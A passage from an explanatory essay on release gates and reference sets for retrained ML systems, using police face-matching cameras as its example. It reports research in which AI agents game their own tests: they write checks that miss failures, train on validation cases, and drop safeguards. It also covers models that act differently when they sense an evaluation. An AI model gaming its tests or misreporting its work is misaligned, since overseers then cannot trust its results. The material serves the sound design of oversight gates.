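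A larger set usually helps, but it can also make a gate more likely to approve a harmful change. In a study by So and colleagues, agents had four overlapping written safeguards, such as one against logging in with another user's password. Deleting one safeguard barely changed the measured harm, because the others still prevented it. With fewer checks to carry out, the agent sometimes completed more tasks. A larger test detects this small, real gain more reliably, so the gate approves the deletion more often. At one setting for how much a safeguard reduced task completion, paired tests on 20 tasks kept all six agents protected, while paired tests on 40 tasks left all six unprotected.

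The camera software could lose protection in the same way. Suppose it sends an alert only when two video frames agree. If the network makes no false matches from single frames in the reference set, a candidate without the two-frame rule will find more wanted people and pass. The force would not discover that it needed the rule until the network got worse. Freezing the safety text preserved the overlapping protection in work by So and colleagues, which suggests that retraining software should not be able to edit such rules.

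### Failures too rare for the set

Some failures are serious but too rare to noticeably change a score. If a network has a true failure rate p, the chance that it passes all n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. After n cases with no failures, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

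Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, including within groups defined by age or sex. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits it to samples of more than 30 and warns readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. That warning applies to the cameras too, because if nobody follows up on a wrongly matched passer-by, the case looks free of error.

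Suppose the network checks 5,000 passers-by who are not on the wanted list and flags none of them. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent. If the cameras see a million such people a day, this result is still compatible with 600 false alerts daily. The force needs about 300,000 cases without a failure to certify that the system takes no more than one wrongful action in 100,000 cases. If there is one failure, it needs about 474,000 cases in all.

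Labels become a problem at this scale as well. If only one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail 300 times in 300,000 cases, and someone will have to investigate each apparent failure. Curators can make almost 300,000 pairs of different people from just 775 volunteers, but these can't replace 300,000 independent cases because each volunteer appears in 774 pairs. One easily confused face can therefore affect 774 results.

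In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety from deaths and injuries before release.

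Driverless cars have since begun to cover distances on this scale, but in service rather than in tests before release. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Such evidence is harder to use with a weekly release cycle, because each new face network is a different system. Engineers can use 300,000 error-free cases from last week's version to certify this week's only if they can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

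The force can learn more from frequent events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles could be enough to test claims about injuries and crashes, which happen much more often than deaths. Similarly, the force can use a reference set to measure false matches far more precisely than wrongful arrests. It would still have to find out how often a false match leads to an arrest, which depends on its officers as well as the network.

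### Small losses that add up

A gate that required proven improvement would block many useful updates, such as a security repair that leaves accuracy unchanged. Engineers therefore often allow some slack, which is the amount of score a candidate can lose and still pass. Enforcing a small slack takes a large reference set. Suppose two face networks give different answers on 2 percent of pairs, and the force wants to rule out a loss of more than half a percentage point. If it accepts a 5 percent risk of passing a network that is exactly half a point worse, and wants an 80 percent chance of passing one that is just as accurate, it needs about 5,000 pairs.

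The larger danger is that losses compound across releases. If a gate compares each candidate only with the incumbent and allows a 5 percent relative loss, each release can lower the standard for the next. Ten releases that each lose the full 5 percent leave 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, of the original score. With weekly releases, a network that began at 97 percent would fall to 58 percent in ten weeks while passing every test.

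Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. It can arise when trials show only that each new drug is not much worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A candidate had to improve on one measure and lose no more than five points on the other. Each version the simulated manufacturer proposed gained 1.25 points on one measure and lost 2.5 on the other, and the measure that improved alternated from one version to the next.

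A gate that compared each candidate only with the incumbent approved about nine of these changes. Sensitivity fell from about 0.79 to 0.715 and specificity to 0.719, although every change had seemed an acceptable trade-off. Gates that also compared candidates with earlier versions kept both measures close to 0.78.

The obvious remedy is to compare each new version with the first approved version as well. If the force allows a total relative loss of 5 percent from that version, and the set is large enough to measure the difference, a network that started at 97 percent can never pass with a true score much below 92 percent, however many releases come between. The U.S. Code requires a similar fixed comparison for medical devices whose makers have an approved plan for future changes. When regulators judge whether a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, they may compare it only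 with the version approved before those changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives guidance on such plans for AI software.

The first version can't replace the incumbent as the standard, though. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the first version had a sensitivity of only 0.70, and candidates improved for 15 rounds before their performance began to rise and fall. A gate that compared candidates only with the first version let later versions lose much of that improvement, since they still beat the weak original. Sensitivity ended at 0.75 under that gate, compared with 0.80 under the incumbent-only gate and under gates that compared each candidate with every version approved so far.

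Comparing each candidate with every approved version was the only approach that did well in both simulations, but it slows down good changes. When candidates improved quickly, one such gate averaged a sensitivity of 0.757 over the run, compared with 0.771 for the incumbent-only gate. Feng and colleagues doubted that a fully automatic policy could control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly. They suggested that experts do a thorough review every couple of years and let the automatic gate work in between.

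A standard can also go out of date. If the city replaces its yellow street lamps with white ones, a network that adapts to white light may score lower on the original pictures. Engineers who strictly compare it with the first version on those pictures would then reject a network that works better on today's streets. They can also run the stored first version on current pictures to check whether the candidate does worse than it under present conditions.

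Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, separate these effects in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*. They measure learning by running the new and old models on the same current data, so that an easier test set isn't mistaken for a better model. They also measure retention, the new model's performance on earlier test sets, and give older sets less weight. In their experiments, each set's weight falls by about 39 percent with every further update. If the camera force used that rate in its weekly cycle, a set would lose 86 percent of its weight in four weeks, and the gate would soon be comparing the network only with its recent past. With a slower rate, older sets would count for longer. People who know which conditions have gone for good should choose the rate, because each old case that loses its weight no longer limits how far the network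 may decline.

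## What repeated use does to a frozen set

A frozen set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, even though its files never change. Each time a release gate passes or fails a candidate, whoever builds the next version learns a little about the hidden cases. After enough verdicts, new versions can score well because they suit those particular cases, while doing no better in real use. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. It goes further than the winner's curse, in which a gate picks the luckiest of several candidates, because earlier results also shape what the builder tries next.

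This can happen even if nobody reads the scores. Each camera candidate learns from the matches made by the last version that passed the gate, so it depends on every earlier pass-or-fail result.

### How verdicts give away the answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions that needs very little information. Suppose a reference set holds 2,000 pairs of faces, and the attacker has no face recogniser. The attacker fills in 400 answer sheets by coin toss and learns only whether each sheet scores above 50 percent. About 200 sheets pass. For each pair, the attacker then takes the majority answer from those 200 sheets. Each sheet is slightly better than chance on this set, and the majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final sheet gets about 60 percent of the pairs right. On new pairs, the same method would still get only about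 50 percent right.

The false advantage grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of cases. A retraining loop that makes random changes and keeps whatever passes can gradually gain a false advantage too, even if it wasn't designed to cheat.

### Telling the builder less

Engineers could avoid the problem by collecting fresh cases for every test, but few have the resources to. Two methods from 2015 let them reuse a set by limiting what the builder learns from it.

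*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout. The builder can study the training data freely but can query the test cases only through a program, Thresholdout, which compares a model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program confirms only that. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added, so that no single case has much effect on the answer. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of test cases, as long as the scores don't disagree too often. That condition is hard to meet for a face network, because large neural networks often score far better on their training pictures than on new ones. Most queries would then count as disagreements and use up the set.

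The Ladder suits a release gate better. It publishes a new score only when a candidate beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The coin-tossing attack fails because a few lucky submissions soon raise the best score, and hardly any later submission beats it. On an ordinary scoreboard, the attacker's false advantage grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

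The Ladder does little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition, the rankings barely changed. But a builder whose candidate fails doesn't find out how badly it failed, which makes faults harder to trace.

### A budget of tests

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a release-testing tool built on these ideas. An integration team supplies the labelled cases and writes the condition for passing, and a development team submits models. The condition might require a new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, with the difference measured to within one point at 99.99 percent reliability, for up to 32 models. The tool calculates how many labelled cases this takes. The integration team decides in advance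 whether results too close to the limit to call count as passes or failures.

If the developers never learn the results, the calculation is simple. The tool accepts every model and sends its verdicts to an address that the developers can't read. None of the H models then depends on the test cases, and the chance that at least one of the H measurements is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this the union bound. To keep the total risk at δ, the tool allows each test a risk of δ/H, and the basic Hoeffding formula becomes

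n = ln(H/δ) / (2ε²).

If the developers do see each verdict, the second model may depend on the first result, the third on the first two, and so on. But H verdicts of pass or fail can form only 2^H different sequences. Renggli and colleagues treat the developer as a fixed rule that turns each sequence into a next model, so no more than 2^H models could ever reach the test. Spreading the risk over all of them gives

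n = ln(2^H/δ) / (2ε²) = (H·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For δ = 0.0001 and 32 tests, the tool asks for these numbers of labelled cases:

| What the test measures | Tolerance | Verdicts withheld | Verdicts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model's accuracy | 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| New model's accuracy | 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| New model's accuracy minus the old one's | 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |
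| New model's accuracy minus the old one's | 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |

A single test with a one-point tolerance requires about 46,000 cases, and 31 more tests add only 38 percent to that if developers don't see the verdicts. If they do, each further test adds about 3,500 cases. Comparing two models requires more cases because the basic method allows for error in each score separately, but the tool can greatly reduce the number when the models rarely disagree. If they give different answers on no more than 10 percent of cases, a one-point tolerance requires about 29,000 cases with verdicts withheld and 67,000 with verdicts revealed.

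After the 32nd test, an alarm prompts the integration team to supply a new set, and the developers can use the old one for practice. With weekly retraining, a set lasts about seven months.

The camera force can't use the column with the smaller numbers of cases as it stands, because an automatic gate reveals the test result whenever it releases a candidate. As a compromise for tests that nearly always give the same result, Renggli and colleagues suggest retiring the set the first time the result differs. Until then the developer has seen only identical results, so the smaller number of cases is enough. If most weekly updates pass, the force could collect 63,000 pairs instead of 157,000 and replace them after the first failure. But if a candidate failed in the second week, the force would already have to replace the whole set.

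Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 cases in an eight-hour day, at two seconds each. That pace may be realistic for simple labels, such as whether a short message sounds angry, but it is much too fast for face pairs. If three people each spent one minute on every pair, 157,000 pairs would take about 7,850 hours, or six people working full time for the seven months the set lasts. The 6,279 pairs needed for a five-point tolerance would take one person about eight weeks, but a gate that loose could miss a serious decline.

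### Less overfitting than the theory allows

These formulas protect against the worst possible builder, and actual builders have done much less damage. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image sets that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and recent models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images.

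The models kept almost the same order on the new images, and each point of progress on the old sets corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If years of tuning had severely overfitted the models to the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they varied how consistently paid workers had to agree on an image before it entered the set, average accuracy changed by about 14 points, although every image was correctly labelled. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated all the models' scores by a similar amount.

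Curators who replace an overused set will face the same difficulty, so they should score the current version and the stored first version on both the old set and the new one.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which competitors see their score after every submission, and a private part, which it uses for the final ranking. The two scores stayed close, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best entries, any overfitting typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

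The exceptions had very small test sets or splits that weren't properly random. One had about 4,000 cases, but they came from only seven people. Thousands of face pairs made from a few dozen volunteers would have the same weakness. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, far fewer than the 157,000 that the worst-case formula requires.

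One possible reason for the difference is that people behave rather like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learns little about the individual test cases. Another possible reason is that the models people actually build resemble one another, which leaves less room to overfit to the peculiarities of a test set.

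### When software does the trying

Neither explanation is certain to hold for automated optimisers, which can test more candidates in a night than a research group does in a year. If a program tests 1,000 candidates with a tolerance of one point, the formulas require about 81,000 cases if the verdicts are withheld and 3.5 million if they are revealed.

Recent experiments are mostly reassuring about programs that are given only scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose their settings, such as the learning rate, directly by test score. This inflated the scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs, and the rankings hardly changed. It was a mild test, because the search drew settings at random and didn't use earlier results to choose later ones.

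Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied agents that use earlier results. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude rewrote training programs for eight tasks, making up to several hundred attempts at each. When the agents saw only a score for each model, the models performed about as well on held-out cases as on the scored ones. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best, so a gate can withhold the exact score without slowing such a search.

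The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation cases themselves and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than performance on unseen cases. Many agents had trained on the validation cases. To detect this, the researchers gave a fresh agent the training data and a short description of the winning method, but no validation cases. At all 38 checkpoints, the fresh agent failed to reproduce the score, compared with only 6 of the other 64. Engineers could check a suspiciously good face network the same way, by having a separate program rebuild it from a short description of its method.

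Results from other automated systems are mixed. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that AI research agents overfit as their searches get longer, and cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final entry by its true test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is luck, because choosing by test score also benefits from the score's random error. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, most agents' repeated improvements carried over to a setting they had not worked on.

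A loop that repairs individual failures it finds in the reference set is riskier. *MAGNET* (2026) describes one that uses the same evaluation set to diagnose errors, choose between fixes and decide when to stop. The paper acknowledges the danger of overfitting. If camera software worked like this, it could learn to tell apart the particular brothers in the set without getting any better at telling brothers apart in general.

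### Thirty versions of a sports assistant

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a long run of automated updates to an assistant built at the Chinese company Alibaba. The assistant answers questions about sports, such as how many games a player won. Software looks for recurring mistakes and rewrites the assistant's instructions and skill documents to correct them. The developers scored 30 successive versions on one fixed test set. The score combines factual correctness and faithfulness to the retrieved evidence with qualities such as readability. It rose from 78.2 for the first version to 89.0 for the last, with some declines in between and a peak of 89.5 at version 19.

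Because the questions and the scoring procedure stayed the same, the rise is good evidence that 29 rounds of automatic editing did not ruin the assistant's existing ability to answer those questions. It is weaker evidence of how much the assistant improved on other questions. Suppose none of the 29 updates had any real effect, but each moved the measured score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of one point. A gate that kept only the updates with higher scores would still raise the measured score by 0.4 points per round on average, or 11.6 points in all, more than the whole rise.

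The assistant's gate probably did not work that way. The declines show that some lower-scoring versions survived, and Chen and colleagues describe deciding whether to accept each update by testing it on a separate sample of recent questions that had not been used to draft it. On 500 questions, 100 of them written by an AI agent from trending topics, factual correctness rose from 75.8 for the original assistant to 86.3 for the evolved one. This gain makes pure overfitting to the fixed set unlikely, although some of it may come from a newly trained database model rather than the rewritten instructions.

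An AI model judged factual correctness in that comparison, and automated assessments also guided the updates. If the software learned what an automated judge rewards, testing it on new questions would not reveal that. User data can't resolve this either. The share of people who returned a week after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October as in July, but the basketball calendar had also changed, and Chen and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to the upgrade.

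The fixed set also can't measure how well the assistant handles the questions people ask now. Before the upgrade, the assistant's weekly factual accuracy in service had fallen from 88 to 75 percent in eight weeks as users' questions and the underlying data changed. A fixed set of old questions could have missed much of that decline.

A better test of the 10.8-point rise would run the first and last versions on several hundred new questions and have people mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them. A police force could prepare for the same check by holding back part of its reference set from the weekly gate from the first day. If the network's score has risen by five points on the weekly cases but by only one on the held-back cases, most of the apparent progress came from reusing the set.

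## Why the system must not write or see its own tests

A police force could save its curators time by letting the AI agent that already repairs its camera network maintain the tests too. The agent would add new face pairs when conditions changed and delete outdated ones. It would then decide both how the network behaves and what counts as good behaviour.

The agent's tests would share the network's mistakes, just as a test made from the network's own log would. The agent could also make the tests easier without intending to cheat. If blurred night pairs keep failing, it may remove them because it judges them too poor to label. Sometimes it will be right, but either way the score rises without the network getting any better at night.

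### Checks that share their author's assumptions

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) gives an example from Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. An AI agent wrote a program to play the game, with checks meant to raise an alarm if the program's assumptions stopped holding. One check confirmed that whenever the submarine reached a diver, the number of divers on board rose by one. The researchers then changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine never reached another diver and rescues fell to zero, but no alarm went off because the check had nothing to test.

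Cao and colleagues made changes like this in five kinds of task and counted a failure when a program lost more than half its original score. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote checks that missed 52 percent of the failures in Seaquest, 55 percent in another arcade game and 64 percent in managing a simulated online service. The checks missed 89 percent when the task was to compile a daily report from several apps, but caught all eight in a survival game. In the first three tasks, a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7 to 9 percent.

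Codex wrote better checks after it received a paragraph explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back. The share of failures they missed fell from 69 to 6 percent for new Seaquest programs and from 95 percent to zero for the daily reports. Three open models that received the same paragraph still missed 84 to 100 percent of failures in the report task.

A strong agent's tests can therefore be useful, and engineers need not forbid them. But the researchers could tell good checks from bad ones only because they caused the failures themselves and scored the results separately. Their loop also kept or discarded a program based on how well it did the task, so an agent gained nothing by writing easy checks. An agent can gain by writing easy tests when those tests decide which version goes into service.

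### The SEAL experiment

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied such loops. They gave seven language models a weak program for playing an Atari game and a file of tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the model read the code and the latest test results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The models themselves did not change. The five games were Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man.

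After the last round, the researchers measured each program's deployment score, its average over 30 complete games. They changed the conditions slightly, for example by making the game sometimes repeat the player's previous action. The models never saw this score, and it did not affect which programs survived.

Without any protection, all 35 model-game pairs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's Pong program had a self-score of 1.00 and lost every game 21–0. Six of the 15 were only slightly worse than random: they were Pong programs that scored −21, the lowest possible score, while random play averages −20.7. Still, nobody would have guessed from the self-scores alone that these programs had learned nothing useful.

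Some programs never played well, and others got worse after they had improved. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a program that scored 17.6. Its later edits lowered the score to 7.5, raised it to 18.1 and finally left it at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of the model's own tests throughout.

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps its tests for debugging, but they no longer decide what is released. A separate program, the audit, runs the incumbent and the candidate on hidden game set-ups that appear in neither the agent's tests nor the final evaluation. If the incumbent scores b and the candidate scores c, the gate accepts the candidate when

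c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ·|b|).

The last term, the slack, is the larger of a fixed share ρ of the incumbent's score and the minimum δ_min. With ρ = 0.1 and an incumbent score of 14, a candidate needs at least 12.6, provided δ_min is no more than 1.4. Because the rule compares each candidate only with the incumbent, small permitted losses can add up over many releases.

The audit must be external, so that the agent can't choose easy cases, and confidential, so that the agent can't adapt to the cases or scores. It must return only "accept" or "reject", because a numerical score would give the agent a new target. When the audit rejects a candidate, the system must keep the old version, including the old tests. Otherwise the agent could lose a useful program even though the audit had detected the decline.

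### How much the sealed audit added

The researchers also tried two restrictions on the agent's own tests. One allowed the agent to change its tests only by making them stricter, and the other required a candidate to beat a trivial player. On Breakout, each restriction gave four of the six models lower scores than they got with no protection. An agent can write stricter tests for situations that rarely matter, and a program that has lost most of its skill may still beat a trivial player.

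A fairer rival to SEAL was a gate that used the agent's own tests but also kept the old program and tests whenever it rejected a candidate. Guo and colleagues compared the two on Breakout with equal numbers of proposals, so that neither could win simply by making more attempts. The final deployment scores were:

| Model | No protection | Self-written gate, old version kept | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
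| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Mean | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

Keeping old versions accounts for most of the improvement. The self-written gate achieved 6.2 of SEAL's 7.7-point gain. Without protection, programs finished an average of 6.9 points below their best score, compared with 0.5 under the self-written gate and 0.4 under SEAL. The sealed audit added the other 1.5 points, but this is modest evidence from a pilot with four models, one of which did slightly better without the audit.

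SEAL had a much larger lead in another set of Breakout runs, averaging 21.6 compared with 9.6 for the self-written gate across the five models with results for both. The number of proposals was not equalised in those runs, so extra attempts may explain part of the difference.

The evidence for hiding the audit's scores is also limited. Six models averaged 15.4 when the researchers revealed the scores after rejections and 21.5 when the scores stayed secret. Most of that gap came from one model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, whose three runs under SEAL differed by as much as 52 points. Bertran and colleagues' agents, which were given scores but no test cases, showed little overfitting. The case for secrecy therefore rests more on the theory of leakage and on the fact that withholding a score has almost no downside.

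SEAL also helped in games other than Breakout. In 12 comparisons across three of them, it improved the final score in nine, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Both ties were Pong programs that lost every point with or without SEAL, because the agent never found a skill for the gate to preserve.

Atari games are unusually easy to audit because the game software computes a score. SEAL's audit was a program that used no human labels, so the study supports using an external gate but didn't test whether a human-verified set can serve as one. Street cameras produce no such score, so the force's audit would be only as accurate as the labels in its reference set.

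### A limit on what a gate can learn

An agent that examines its own work more carefully can still miss a decline if good and bad candidates produce nearly the same evidence. Guo and colleagues express this as a limit on any gate:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

Here α is the chance that the gate rejects a good candidate, and β is the chance that it accepts a bad one. P₊ and P₋ are the probability distributions of the gate's observations when the candidate is good and when it is bad. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any observable event under P₊ and P₋. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution for good and bad candidates, and 1 if they always separate the two.

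A gate accepts after some observations and rejects after the rest, so acceptance is an event that depends on the evidence. The gate accepts good candidates with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β. The difference, 1 − α − β, therefore can't be greater than TV, and rearranging gives the formula.

Suppose the camera agent builds all its tests from the network's own log, and the distance is only 0.05. The two error rates must then add up to at least 0.95, so a gate that rejects 5 percent of good networks must accept at least 90 percent of bad ones, however it analyzes the log. If pairs confirmed by fingerprints let the gate accept 95 percent of good networks and only 20 percent of bad ones, the error rates add up to 0.25.

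An agent's own evidence can still be useful. After Codex learned what its checks were for, it added one requiring rescues to continue within a set time, which separated working Seaquest programs from broken ones. An external audit helps only if it can make the same distinction. In a longer Breakout run under SEAL, the second version the gate accepted raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the deployment score from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further damage, but the run never recovered its earlier performance.

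### Measuring the strength of a verifier

Engineers therefore need to test the verifier, the program, model or person that judges whether a change is good. In their study of an agent platform at the software company Uniphore, Wang and Qi measure its strength by its agreement with a more trusted reference. They use the Matthews correlation, which can be written as

σ = (A·R − a·r) / √((A + a)(A + r)(R + a)(R + r)).

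A and R are the numbers of correct approvals and correct rejections, and a and r are the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement. A verifier that always gives the same answer is scored as 0, even if its accuracy is high. If 95 percent of weekly camera updates were harmless, a gate that approved everything would be right 95 percent of the time and would never stop a bad update.

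Wang and Qi tested an AI judge on 80 attempts at simulated airline customer-service tasks. Their reference was a program that checked almost entirely whether the booking database ended in the correct state. The judge correctly approved 30 attempts and rejected 38, but wrongly approved 4 and rejected 8. Its strength was therefore

(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70.

That estimate is uncertain because the 80 attempts were four attempts at each of only 20 tasks. All four wrong approvals came from one task, and the eight wrong rejections from two. When Wang and Qi allowed for this by resampling whole tasks, the 95 percent interval for the judge's strength ran from 0.36 to 1.00.

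A single score also doesn't show which mistakes a verifier makes. Another verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a model answer, scored 0.67, close to the judge's score. It wrongly approved 21 percent of failed attempts, compared with the judge's 10 percent, but wrongly rejected fewer successful ones. Twenty tasks are too few to establish these differences, but if they are real, a police force that considers a bad release worse than a delayed good one should prefer the judge. To show with 95 percent confidence that a verifier wrongly approves no more than 5 percent of failures, engineers would need to test it on about 59 separate failed tasks and find no wrong approvals.

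Wang and Qi could not confirm that weaker verifiers choose worse changes, though this seems plausible. They randomly flipped an increasing share of the reference's verdicts and measured how much worse the chosen version was than a perfect verifier's choice. The average loss rose from zero to 6.7 percentage points as verifier strength fell from 1 to about 0, but the trend was not statistically significant. The candidates were so similar that even a random choice led to only a small loss.

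### A gate that fails without an error

On Uniphore's platform, an AI judge scored each set of training examples from 0 to 1 before the platform used the set to update a model. Its instructions were to reward variety and lower the score if too many examples came from the same task. Engineers assumed the judge worked because it always returned a score.

In the deployed setting, the judge returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether one task supplied a third of the examples or more than four fifths. It gave the same score when Wang and Qi removed every mention of this imbalance from its instructions and input. Across 37 configurations, nine gave a constant score at every level of imbalance, and none reported an error. All nine used the smallest of three judge models. The small model ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so that count is weak evidence that the choice of model matters, but the two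 larger models' scores did change with the imbalance when they received identical inputs.

Wang and Qi suggest two checks that take little compute. In the first, engineers remove the property that the gate is supposed to judge and see whether the score changes. For the camera network, they could replace the candidate's outputs with random guesses. If the gate still passes the candidate, it may be reading last week's results file or ignoring the results altogether. Wang and Qi needed 40 calls to the judge for this check.

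The second check is to confirm that the gate's settings take effect. Engineers send an input whose answer should change if the software ignores a setting, then check whether the answer changes. Three of Uniphore's settings failed, one because the company's own gateway removed the required output format from requests without reporting it. Similarly, a face-matching gate's configuration file might set a limit of 0.5 percentage points while the running program uses an old value of 5. Engineers should repeat both checks whenever they change the judge model, its instructions or the request format, because the same gate can work in one configuration and fail in another.

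Uniphore's gate improved when Wang and Qi replaced the judge's general instruction with a numerical rule to give a score of at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge followed this rule in all 30 runs, while the original wording never produced a score that low on the same inputs.

Even a gate that responds to its input may miss most changes. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of a self-evolving agent's behaviour-changing rewrites different tests would reject. The tests already in the code's repository rejected 25.3 percent. A suite found by automated search rejected 59.9 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0 percent. Camera engineers could test their gate in a similar way by damaging copies of the network, for instance by training one on swapped names, and counting how many the gate stops.

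### Agents that build their successors or recognise a test

If the agent that maintains the cameras is itself updated, a good face-matching score doesn't show that the new agent will make good repairs next month. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of evidence for self-improvement, reports that a coding agent's own benchmark score can diverge from the performance of the agents it produces. Engineers can test the new agent's repairs directly by giving the old and new agents identical copies of the network to repair and comparing the results on sealed cases.

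Recent AI models also often remark that they may be under test, so results on a recognisable set may not carry over to real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43 percent of transcripts in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model's awareness of a test had influenced a choice. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse, not better, in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was under test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Curators who test a maintenance agent should therefore give it jobs that look like its ordinary repair requests, with nothing in the file names or instructions to reveal what they are measuring.

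## When the world changes and the reference set does not

Even a sealed and carefully labelled reference set records the world as it was when the curators collected its pictures. A camera network can score 95 percent on it every week for a year while its results on the street become much worse.

### Inputs, frequencies and correct answers

Sometimes the inputs change, as when people wear scarves in winter or the city buys cameras whose lenses stretch faces near the edge of the picture. This doesn't change whether two photographs show the same person, but the network now has to judge pictures unlike any in the reference set. Engineers can measure the effect only if curators collect new pictures.

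Some kinds of pictures can become more common even when no new kinds appear. As the days shorten, night pairs make up more of the traffic, and the network's overall error rate rises even though it does no worse than before on either day or night pairs. Engineers can see this without new pictures by reweighting their existing scores to match the new traffic.

A change in the number of wanted people can matter even more. Suppose the network finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other passers-by. If one passer-by in 10,000 is wanted, nearly half of its alerts are right. If a round of arrests reduces that to one in 100,000, only about 8 percent are right. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, apply the same arithmetic to governments that search for dissidents. If a system is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of them real threats,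 it will flag those ten and roughly 10,000 innocent people.

Correct answers can change too. A label that records whether the network should send an alert about a man becomes wrong when a court withdraws the warrant, and the test then penalizes a network that correctly follows the new wanted list. Labels of identity don't have this problem, because two photographs of the same man will always show the same man. Curators can therefore avoid most of these errors by storing only identities in the set and looking up each person's status on the day of the test.

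### Face masks in 2020

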